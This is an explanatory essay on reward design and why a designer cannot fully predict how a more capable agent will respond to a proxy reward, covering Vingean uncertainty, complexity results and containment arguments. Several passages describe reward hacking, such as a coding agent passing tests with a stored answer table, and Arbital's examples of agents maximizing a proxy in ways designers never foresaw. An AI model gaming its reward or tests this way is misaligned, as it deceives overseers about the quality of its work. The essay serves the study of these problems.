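# Limits on predicting how a more capable agent will respond to a reward

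## What does it mean to predict an agent's response to a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a method of building software agents by scoring what they do. A designer, who may be a person or a team, writes a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and a training process adjusts the agent to raise that number. Engineers have used the method to produce programs that play board games, control robots and, on a large scale in recent years, write software. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify how to get one. The designer therefore leaves the behaviour open, and an agent that plans better than the designer may settle on behaviour the designer never considered. Computer scientists, economists and a science-fiction writer have all asked how much of that behaviour the designer can know beforehand.

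### The terms, in one example

For example, a coding agent might receive a program, a request to make it sort lists of names, and ten tests. Each test feeds the program one list and compares the output with the right answer. The agent earns one point for each test its program passes.

The agent's environment is everything it acts on and the rules for how that changes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the agent has). For the coding agent, a state is the contents of the files plus whatever the agent has read so far, and an action is an edit or a command. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking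 each action in each state at each step.

The reward function assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. Here it counts passed tests, though a designer can instead reward the agent only when every test passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short Python example that copies the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the run exceeds three seconds. Code this short has a large effect on the agent. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Training makes it steadily better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but swapping the signs makes the same training improve it at losing, which in Reversi amounts to mastering a different game.

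The designer wants the coding agent to write a program that sorts any list of names, including lists with accents and duplicates, and that a colleague can still read a year later. This is the true objective, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The ten tests cover only ten lists, so the number of tests passed is a proxy reward, meaning the reward function actually used to stand in for the true objective. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), researchers widely regard the pass/fail result of a test suite as the most reliable reward for coding tasks like this one. But a test suite can pass a wrong program (a false positive), so that training reinforces the wrong behaviour, or fail a correct one (a false negative), so that training penalises the right behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the proxy reward but does badly on the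 true objective.

### A problem on two levels

The designer picks a reward function R, and the agent picks a policy. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π collects on average under R in the given environment. Write R* for the true objective, supposing for a moment that someone had managed to put it into the form of a reward function. The agent's best responses to R are the policies that score as high as any policy can:

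BR(R) = { π : V(π, R) ≥ V(π′, R) for every policy π′ }

The designer's problem is then:

choose R to make V(π, R*) as large as possible, where π belongs to BR(R).

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then chooses the best response. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a version in which the leader can only add reward at certain states, up to a fixed budget. Their main application is network security, where a defender plants decoy machines so that an attacker, who plans the route with the most reward through the network, ends up at one. They also describe a teacher who bases the whole grade on the final exam, and whose students then skip the homework and cram the night before.

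If the designer could give the agent R* and the agent always found a best response, the upper-level problem would be trivial, because no policy does better on the true objective than a best response to R*. Usually the designer cannot provide R* and has to choose among proxy rewards based on the behavior each one produces.

In the sorting example, BR(R) contains more than one policy. A general sorting routine earns ten points, and so does a program that looks up the ten expected answers in a stored table. Since R doesn't distinguish between them, knowing that the agent will play a best response isn't enough to predict which program the designer will get. The problem as written above can be read optimistically, with the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour, or pessimistically, with the follower breaking them against the leader. The test count is an excellent reward under the optimistic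 reading but close to worthless under the pessimistic one. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes AI alignment in the same leader-and-follower terms, also allows for several optimal policies.

A small change in the reward can also abruptly change the best response. Suppose the designer deducts a ten-thousandth of a point for each line of code. The routine and the table no longer tie, and the shortest program that passes all ten tests now scores highest, whichever kind it is. This would still be true if the penalty were a thousand times smaller. Wu and colleagues use this discontinuity to explain why a leader who is slightly wrong about the follower's reward can lose a great deal.

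A designer comparing two proxy rewards therefore needs to know how the agent will respond to each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include a model of the agent in their definition of the reward design problem, along with the true reward, the environment and the set of candidate proxy rewards. When an agent takes little compute to train, a computer can find its response by trial. The method in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) has an outer level that scores each candidate reward by how well the resulting policy does on the designer's primary reward, and it can neutralise a harmful auxiliary reward by setting a parameter to zero. This requires a primary reward that a computer can evaluate and an agent that the designer can train and observe before anything depends on it. A designer who lacks either has to reason about the response in advance.

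### Best responses and learned responses

The best response, BR(R), depends only on the reward and the environment. The learned response is the policy that a particular training process produces, and it may be much worse than the best response. It also depends on the learning algorithm, the size of the model, the amount of training and, to some degree, chance.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports one coding agent's results at successive stages of training, on 270 software problems held out from that training. The starting model solved 31.9% of them at the first attempt. This rose to 35.2% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and to 43.0% after reinforcement learning. On the 230 problems in the training set, the final agent solved only 45.7% at the first attempt and 63.5% in at least one of eight attempts. A best response would solve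 every solvable problem at the first attempt, so this agent was far from one even on problems it had trained on.

Results also varied with the training method. From the same 35.2% starting point, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness reached 39.6%. The full method, which also rewarded the agent's checking of its own work and credited particular pieces of its output, reached 43.0%. A control run that assigned the same amount of credit but shuffled where it went reached 40.0%. Three points on 270 problems is about eight problems, so the ranking of these variants is less certain than the overall gain from training.

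Because learners don't fully optimize the reward they are given, even a designer who could write down R* might do better to give the agent a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit this observation to Singh and colleagues, who made it in 2010 about agents with limited abilities. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for passing all ten tests, a beginner that never does so always earns zero and has nothing to learn from. Giving it a point for each test it passes lets it improve gradually.

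The response also changes during training. Incomplete tests let coding agents earn full credit for unsolved tasks, and Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, note that some of these weaknesses surface only as the policy improves, so repairs made before training miss them. They therefore patch the tests while training runs. A designer who tries a reward on a weaker learner (a smaller, cheaper or less trained agent) observes one learned response to it, and a more capable agent may produce another. Theory mostly deals with the best response, which has a definition one can reason from, but the designer has to deal with the learned response.

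### Actions, properties and outcomes

The hardest thing to predict is the coding agent's exact actions, including every command it issues and the text of the program it submits. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, calls a system unpredictable in this sense if an observer who knows its final goals still cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" it will take to reach them. He adds that statistical guesses can still beat chance.

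A property of an agent's actions is often easier to predict than its exact policy, because many policies can share that property. For example, the textbook's reward function gives no reward to a program that takes longer than three seconds. If the agent can write a program that passes the tests in time, every best response submits one that finishes within the limit. We can predict this from the reward function without knowing how to sort a list. The agent may not learn a best response, however, so its program may still time out.

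Or the designer may ask only about the outcome, such as whether all ten tests pass or a customer's names come out in the right order. Someone who knew the exact actions and the environment could work out the properties and the outcome. But the properties and the outcome do not determine the exact actions, because many different programs pass the same ten tests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the standard illustration in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the trip began in another part of town. He expects to arrive because he believes the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. In a second example, Yudkowsky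 tries to predict the next chess move of either Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or an ordinary grandmaster. He could only name the move that looked best to him, so his guesses for the two players would be the same. His belief that Kasparov is stronger would change only his forecast of who wins.

One reader commented on the essay that there is nothing strange about this. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The comment is correct, and it makes the claim less mysterious without weakening it. An outcome is predictable when something selects actions for their effect on that outcome and is capable of achieving it. If the heater is too small, the thermostat's setting doesn't reliably predict the room's temperature in winter.

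### Vinge's unwritten story and Deep Blue

The idea that a lesser mind cannot predict the actions of a greater one came to AI research from fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The plot began with trials on a chimpanzee, and his younger sister told him that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and left what he called the important story, about the man, for later. The chimpanzee's story appeared as "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog* in 1966, as he told Strange Horizons.

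Vinge never wrote the story. When he once tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, quotes Vinge's account. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the same difficulty across science fiction, where writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do felt "an opaque wall across the future".

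Yudkowsky restated the author's difficulty as one for designers. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*). If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have foreseen its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to prediction without a machine's help. The programmers did know the criterion the program used to choose its moves, so they could expect it to win even though they could not predict the moves themselves.

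Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting an agent's moves from predicting the outcome. You play chess against Deep Blue and, in each position, assign a probability to each of its legal moves. Being well calibrated is easy, since giving each of 20 legal moves 5% is perfectly calibrated, though not useful. You then play RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than anything you had in mind, and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a poor one. Unless you have the computing power to follow every line of play to its end, you can't predict who will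 win from your probabilities alone. You also have to know how the player selects its moves.

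## Why would computing the exact response require matching the agent's ability?

RandomBlue plays badly because your forecast spreads probability over many moves. If the forecast put 100% on Deep Blue's actual move in every position, RandomBlue would win as often as Deep Blue does, and choosing each move would take only the computation you used to make the forecast.

The same construction works in any decision process. Let π be the agent's policy, and let P be a predictor that takes a state and returns the action the agent will choose there. P can be used as a policy by taking the action it returns in each state. Both policies then choose the same action in every state, so from the same starting state they give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. Therefore V(P, R) = V(π, R), and if π is a best response to R, so is P. If the agent randomises, P has to return the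 agent's action probabilities, and the action is drawn from those.

Anyone who could predict all the agent's actions could take those actions themselves and earn the same score. A predictor that used fewer resources than the agent would therefore provide a way to earn that score with fewer resources. It also follows that if nobody on the design team can score as well as the agent with the tools they have, nobody on the team can predict all its actions with those tools.

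Engineers train models to predict an expert's actions so that the models can do the expert's task themselves. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies this method, called behavior cloning, in which a model learns from recorded runs of the expert and then takes the actions it predicts.

But failing to predict an agent is no sign that the agent is clever. The online discussion *more on predicting agents* starts from a proposal to rank agents by who can predict whom. One objection is that a true random number generator would then rank highest.

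### A predictor for every reward is a planner

Predicting Deep Blue's moves takes skill at chess. A designer choosing between rewards needs broader skill, because each candidate reward sets the agent a different task. A procedure that could take any reward function R and return a policy in BR(R) would be a general planner for its environment. Given a reward of +1 for a win at chess, it would return champion play, and given the ten tests from the sorting example, it would return a program that passes them. A designer with such a procedure could solve any task they can write down as a reward, and would hardly need the agent, except perhaps to do the work faster.

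The designer would also have to call this planner many times. Trying 1,000 candidate rewards means solving 1,000 planning problems. Methods that adjust the reward gradually waste fewer attempts, but they require information about how the response shifts as the reward changes. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the reward's parameters on the upper level and a neural network policy on the lower level. Its formulation includes a table with one derivative for each pair of a policy parameter and a reward parameter. With ten reward parameters and a million policy parameters, the table has ten million entries. Even then, the aim is only to find a reward that no small adjustment would improve, judged by one local response.

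In some work on reward design, the designer solves the agent's problem first. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a teacher who computes the optimal policies under the original reward and then writes a new reward that helps an agent learn one of them sooner. This is useful when the teacher can solve the task and the agent can't yet, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to find a solution that nobody has.

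### Predictors that are nearly right

Nobody needs a perfect predictor, so it matters what an imperfect one is worth. Suppose the agent acts for H steps and its total return lies between 0 and 1. Let e be the predictor's error rate: the probability, averaged over the steps, that it names the wrong action in the states the agent visits. Now run the agent and the predictor side by side, with the same luck. They stay together until the first wrong prediction. The probability of at least one wrong prediction in H steps is at most e added up H times, or eH. If there is none, the two returns are equal, and otherwise the predictor loses at most 1. So:

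V(π, R) − V(P, R) ≤ eH

Foster and colleagues give the general form, in which the gap is at most about M × e × H when the return lies between 0 and some maximum M. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) quotes a version published by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, in which the gap is at most about eH². This bound looks worse only because each step can earn up to 1, so the maximum return M is H.

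Suppose an agent makes 40 moves in a game and scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A predictor that is right 99.5% of the time (e = 0.005), used as a player, falls short of the agent's average score by at most 0.005 × 40 = 0.2. If the agent wins 90% of its games, the predictor wins at least 70%. At 97% accuracy, the bound becomes 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. If the errors are independent, this predictor matches the agent through a whole game with probability 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

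How much the errors matter depends on the game. On a narrow path where any wrong step is fatal, the 99.5% predictor survives 40 steps about 82% of the time, so its gap of 0.18 is close to the bound of 0.2. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell proved the bound tight in general, using decision processes with only three states. But in many tasks, a wrong step does less damage. The paper defines a recoverability parameter, μ, as the most that a single wrong action can reduce the reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When e counts the errors in states that the predictor itself reaches, the gap is at most μeH. With μ = 0.02, the 97% predictor's reward is within 0.024 of the agent's.

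A designer who can predict 97% of an agent's moves may play almost as well as the agent, or may lose most of the games the agent would win. The approximate argument also allows for a lot of prediction that takes little skill. Many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a queen, and a weak player who predicts all of those can reach a respectable accuracy while missing every move that decides a game. But the argument does imply that a designer who can't earn the agent's score can't have a predictor whose errors are rare enough and harmless enough to preserve that score.

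### What the argument assumes

A prediction has to be made before the agent acts. After Deep Blue has moved, a grandmaster can often explain why the move was good, but even a correct explanation doesn't let the grandmaster choose the next move. Records of past play are more useful because a model can learn from them. Foster and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies that apply the same rule at every step, the shortfall of a cloned policy shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs and need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total return stays within a fixed range. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game are consistent with this. However, recording the runs requires already having the agent, and the resulting clone is itself a capable agent.

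"Ability" in this argument also has to mean ability within a given time, because a person with enough time can compute a stronger agent's exact response. One reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. If a program examines a million positions per move and a person needs one second for each, predicting one move takes eleven and a half days of continuous work. Someone who played chess this way would choose championship-level moves but run out of time in every game. The reader similarly doubted that Vinge's Principle applies to chess programs unless there is a time limit.

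The requirement to match the agent's ability also assumes that the predictor and the agent have the same information. A designer who reads the agent's plan before the agent carries it out can predict each step, even if the designer could not have written the plan, because the agent has already done the hard part. Conversely, a designer may be unable to predict an agent that has opened a file the designer has never seen, even if the agent is the worse programmer.

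Prediction also doesn't help someone who can't perform the actions. You might foresee exactly where a robot arm will place each screw and still be unable to place sixty a minute. Someone who can copy the agent may also choose not to. In *more on predicting agents*, a commenter imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict the other perfectly, and each thinks their own strategy is better. One of them is wrong and does worse, though they could have done as well by copying the other. The reduction therefore shows only that a predictor could match the agent by copying it.

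Finally, the task must leave room for better play. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no agent can do better than a draw against a competent player. In chess, machines have been ahead of people since 1997, and people still play far from perfectly. In pinball, the ball's path is chaotic. Tiny differences in how it leaves the flipper grow with each bounce, and after a few bounces no intelligence can compute where it will go. A superhuman pinball player would need faster reactions, or shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. Chaos can therefore make the result of an action unpredictable to the designer without giving the agent any advantage, because the agent can't predict it either.

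### When a designer can compute the response

Arbital allows for exceptions in domains so simple and closed that people already know optimal play, and tic-tac-toe is one such domain. Even here, the designer knows the set of best responses but may not know which one the agent will choose. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so to predict the agent's first move, the designer also has to know how it breaks ties.

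Small decision problems yield to a computer. The standard method, value iteration, keeps an estimate W(s) of the best total reward obtainable from each state s and improves it by repeating one update:

W(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimates converge, and the action that gives the maximum in each state is then a best response. With 10,000 states and four actions, one round of updates takes at most 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. The designer can repeat the whole calculation for each candidate reward and compare the results.

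Some problems can be solved by hand. Suppose an agent receives a reward of r for each unit it produces, and the effort of producing q units subtracts q²/2 from its total. Its net reward is rq − q²/2, which is largest at q = r. Anyone who can do this calculation can predict the output of every optimal agent, however sophisticated. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for a less obvious case, in which the agent's actions earn reward but don't affect the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest reward in each state, so the designer can treat each state separately. If a forbidden action has a reward of 10, the best permitted action has a reward of 4, and the designer wants the permitted one to lead by 1, the smallest change lowers the forbidden reward to 6.5 and raises the permitted one to 7.5.

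These cases are consistent with the reduction. The designer can predict the agent because, with a formula or a laptop, the designer can do the task as well as the agent can.

A designer can predict exactly what an agent will do, without understanding its behavior, by running a copy of it with the same observations and random numbers. This still requires matching the agent's ability, because the copy has that ability and takes as much computation to run. The designer can do this only once the agent exists, and must expose the copy to the same situations the agent will face.

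Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. The proof uses a table with a numbered row for each program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit T, and a numbered column for each question. Silence counts as no. If a predictor could fill in any cell within time T, you could use it to write a program that, given question k, looks up program k's answer to question k and gives the opposite. This new program would also meet the time limit, so it would have its own row. In the column with its own number, its answer would have to be the opposite of itself, so no such predictor can exist.

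Lloyd also makes a stronger claim, that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The theorem doesn't support this for every individual decider. For example, you can predict the output of a program that counts to a billion and then answers yes without doing the counting. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, use some form of step-by-step simulation. They do not prove this, and they allow exceptions for obviously inefficient programs. Whether a particular trained agent has an equivalent that needs less computation is therefore an open question about that agent. Anyone who found such an equivalent could use it to replace the agent as well as to predict it.

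### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the reduction as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. The person could then make the same decisions, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof is as good as the reduction and relies on the same assumptions, though it doesn't state them. It covers a person who works unaided and in time, with the superintelligence's information and options, but not one who can run a copy of it. It also rules out only predicting every decision, which is how Yampolskiy defines the claim. Some decisions can still be easy to predict. If a superintelligence is playing tic-tac-toe to win and can do so on its next move, anyone can see where it will put its mark.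 The proof also depends on what "smarter" means. If it means better on average over many tasks, some person may still equal the machine at one of them, and the proof gives no reason why that person couldn't predict it there.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. The proof doesn't support this, and his literature survey quotes a counterexample from Arbital: an AI less competent than a human could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people handle badly.

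Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible is less well supported. A chess program that can only output legal moves may surprise its programmers in every game, but the worst it can do is lose. Safety depends on the outcomes an agent causes, and he accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its steps. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted at a coarser scale even though no computational shortcut exists for predicting them in full detail.

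Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, try to extend the argument to coarse predictions. They consider an algorithm that forecasts whether a system's behaviour leads to acceptable outcomes, and they assume it must be simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could then run the algorithm on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. In their view, no intelligent system can do this with certainty, so no such algorithm can exist.

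The premise about deliberation is the weak point, and they say they have no argument for it from first principles. It is plausible for the exact decision, since a chess player already certain of their next move would have no reason to think about it. But a player can be certain before thinking that the move will be legal. An agent can therefore know some properties of its decision in advance and still have reason to deliberate. Whether acceptable outcomes are among those properties depends on the agent and on what counts as acceptable, so a general argument about deliberation can't settle it.

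### How hard is the computation?

The reduction compares a designer with an agent, while complexity theory measures how the work grows with the size of the problem, whoever does it. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Finding a best response looks easy by this standard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* describes polynomial-time methods for the standard versions of the problem, whether the agent acts for a fixed number of steps or forever. It also proves that these problems are among the hardest solvable in polynomial time, so dividing the work among many processors probably can't make it dramatically faster.

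However, "size" here includes the number of states, and interesting environments have too many states to list. A text file of 1,000 characters, each one of 100 symbols, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and each is a different state for the coding agent, so methods that handle 10,000 states on a laptop don't help. Programmers describe such environments by short rules. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that with such compact descriptions, the time needed to compute an optimal policy provably can't be polynomial in the description's length.

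Planning gets harder still if the agent sees only part of the state, as a coding agent does before it has opened all the files, because it must also plan for what it might learn. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that this version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For problems with an infinite horizon, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports a 1999 result by Madani, Condon and Hanks that no algorithm can find even an approximately optimal policy in every case. So in the hardest cases, a capable agent doesn't compute a best response either. The designer has to predict whatever approximation the agent uses, and the reward alone doesn't determine that approximation.

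These results concern how an agent responds to a fixed reward. Choosing the reward is a separate problem, and its difficulty can have little to do with predicting the agent.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study a case where computing the exact response is easy. The designer knows a finite environment completely and states the task in full, for example as a list of acceptable policies. An algorithm then finds a suitable reward in polynomial time. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then solves a system of linear inequalities for a reward under which the acceptable policies tie for the highest score and the policies that differ by one action score less.

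Sometimes no such reward exists, and the algorithm detects that too. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible with a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Having to list the acceptable policies is a more important restriction for a designer whose agent plans better than they do. Someone who can write that list already knows what good behaviour looks like, action by action. The algorithm converts that knowledge into a reward and doesn't discover any new behaviour.

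Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless the problem classes P and NP are the same, which most computer scientists think is false. For example, Abel and colleagues find that their own problem becomes NP-hard when the reward may take only finitely many values.

Banihashem and colleagues start from an existing reward and look for the smallest change that stops a near-optimal agent from taking forbidden actions. The designer can find an approximate answer efficiently when they want one particular policy, but the problem becomes NP-hard when any policy without forbidden actions will do, even though this is a looser requirement. This is because there can be a huge number of permitted policies, and the designer has to work out which one needs the smallest change to the reward. With 20 states and two permitted actions in each, there are over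 a million. It is hard even to guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the smallest change, where that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

The clearest example is in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), where a designer with a limited budget adds bonuses to an agent's reward. At each of several states, the agent can go right, which earns neither of them anything, or left, which reduces the agent's reward and benefits the designer. The agent is easy to predict because it goes left if the bonus covers its loss. But suppose the budget is 10, and three left turns would reduce the agent's reward by 6, 5 and 5 and earn the designer 9, 7 and 7. Using 6 on the most valuable turn leaves 4, which is too little for another, so the designer earns 9. Using the budget on the other two earns the designer 14. With hundreds of turns, choosing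 which ones to reward becomes the knapsack problem, the well-known NP-hard task of packing the most value into a limited space.

The problem is no easier when the agent learns as it goes. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) considers a player in a long repeated game against an opponent that follows a learning algorithm. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can approximate the best achievable score, and the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

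These hardness results all concern the worst case. A designer's actual problem may have structure that makes it easy, and Banihashem and colleagues found useful rewards in simulations with a method that improves a candidate step by step. The results do rule out a general and efficient method for choosing the best reward, even for a designer who can predict every response.

### A limit of ability, not undecidability

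A different argument for unpredictability comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If you add a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program, the combined program does harm exactly when the original one finishes. A procedure that detected harm in every case would therefore also reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

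*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. The theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, but engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the same reasoning would show that no general test can identify calculators, yet people still make reliable calculators. Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, a general result about program properties. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further and disputes whether that theorem applies to the traits of machines in the way they suppose.

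The limit in the reduction depends entirely on the difference in ability, and it disappears if the designer catches up. Undecidability applies at every level of ability, so even a superintelligence couldn't write a test that is right about every program. A time limit also removes undecidability without removing the limit that comes from ability. Lloyd points out that if a decider must answer by a deadline, with silence counting as no, its decisions become computable, and only the work of computing them remains. Deep Blue played with a clock, so anyone with a copy of the machine could have found its next move by waiting a few minutes, but a programmer without a copy would have had to play chess at Deep Blue's level.

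## If the agent is sure to score well, why may the result still be bad?

A programmer who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still bet sensibly on the result of the game. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the programmer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. A move the programmer considered unlikely is bad news for the opponent if Deep Blue makes it, but good news if RandomBlue does.

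Suppose you judge that in some chess position, move A gives the player a 60% chance of winning, B 50% and C 20%. You expect Deep Blue to choose A with 75% probability, B with 20% and C with 5%. If RandomBlue plays C, it has drawn a bad move by chance. But if Deep Blue plays C, it must have rated C above both A and B, as Arbital points out. It may have found a flaw in A, but for C to beat every alternative, C probably gives a much better chance of winning than the 20% you estimated, so you now expect to lose sooner.

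### The confidence covers only the proxy reward

Your confidence in Deep Blue therefore depends on what you believe it selects its moves to achieve. This causes no trouble in chess, because the program selected moves to win, which is what IBM wanted. For most tasks the designer can supply only a proxy reward R. Believing that the agent plans well then lets you predict V(π, R), its score on the proxy, but not V(π, R*), its value by the true objective. As the coding agent from the sorting example improves, you can be surer that its program will pass all ten tests, but you have no new reason to think that the program sorts names with accents correctly.

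The difference between a high score and a good result is clearer when the agent surprises you. Suppose you chose the ten tests because you expected the agent to write a general sorting routine, but it submits something you thought very unlikely. By the Deep Blue reasoning, you should now be more confident that the program passes. But your only reason to expect a good result was that you expected a particular solution, which the agent didn't submit. The program may be a better routine than any you had in mind, or it may be a table of stored answers, and it would get the same score either way.

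### The option the designer missed

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a designer gets into this position. The designer considers some policies and finds that one of them, X, scores highest on a proxy reward U. The designer correctly judges that X would also be good by the true objective, and concludes that an agent built to maximise U will do X and is worth building. But the agent searches a larger set of policies, which includes X but also an option X′ that scores higher on U and that the designer never considered. In Arbital's example, a designer rewards an AI for producing smiles, thinking that this will make people happy, but the AI could produce many more smiles by converting all available matter into tiny molecular smiley faces.

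The designer may be right about everything they believed about X and still be wrong to conclude that X is the best option, because they know only that it is the best one they considered. To justify that conclusion, they would have to rule out every other policy open to the agent, and an agent that plans better than the designer can reach policies the designer can't list. A larger set of options isn't harmful in itself, since X′ might also be better than X by the true objective. But the designer's reasons for approving of U were all reasons for approving of X.

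Arbital's main example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression. Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits by exploiting its patterns. The New Atlantis (2009), which posted notes during the talk, reported his view that what matters is how much the number of bits falls as the learner improves, not the number itself. On this view, a dark room is boring because a learner can already compress it completely, while music is more interesting because it still has patterns to discover. A caricaturist who captures a famous face in a few lines and a scientist who finds a law have both found a compression. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed this gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, whereas the notes mostly record a theory of human curiosity, art and humour. Either way, the pleasant option X is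 to do art and science.

During questions, Yudkowsky suggested an X′. The agent could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key. Until the key appears, the stream looks random and the agent can't compress it. Afterwards the agent needs to store only the key and a short program. With a 256-bit key and a billion-bit stream, the agent saves nearly a billion bits, far more than it could save with any painting or physical law, and the device can start again at once with a new key.

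Looks (2010) published a version of the objection in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credited it to Steve Rayhawk. A generator turns a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. If n is 30, the sequence is about a billion bits long, and an agent that can't work out the seed needs about that many bits to store the sequence. Once it has the seed, it needs only those 30 bits and the generator's short program. The agent can make this gain in compression as large as it likes by increasing n.

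Looks also worked out when the objection fails. Suppose the agent measures compression only by the length of the compressed file and ignores the time needed to unpack it. It can store the start of the sequence and a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits. The search takes on the order of n × 2ⁿ steps, but those steps don't count, so the agent gains nothing by learning the seed. If running time counts, but only through its logarithm, learning the seed gains at most about log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits when n is 30. The objection holds for agents that can't run such searches, and Schmidhuber designed his principle for those agents. So whether X′ beats X depends on how the reward accounts for computing time, which has no obvious connection with art or science.

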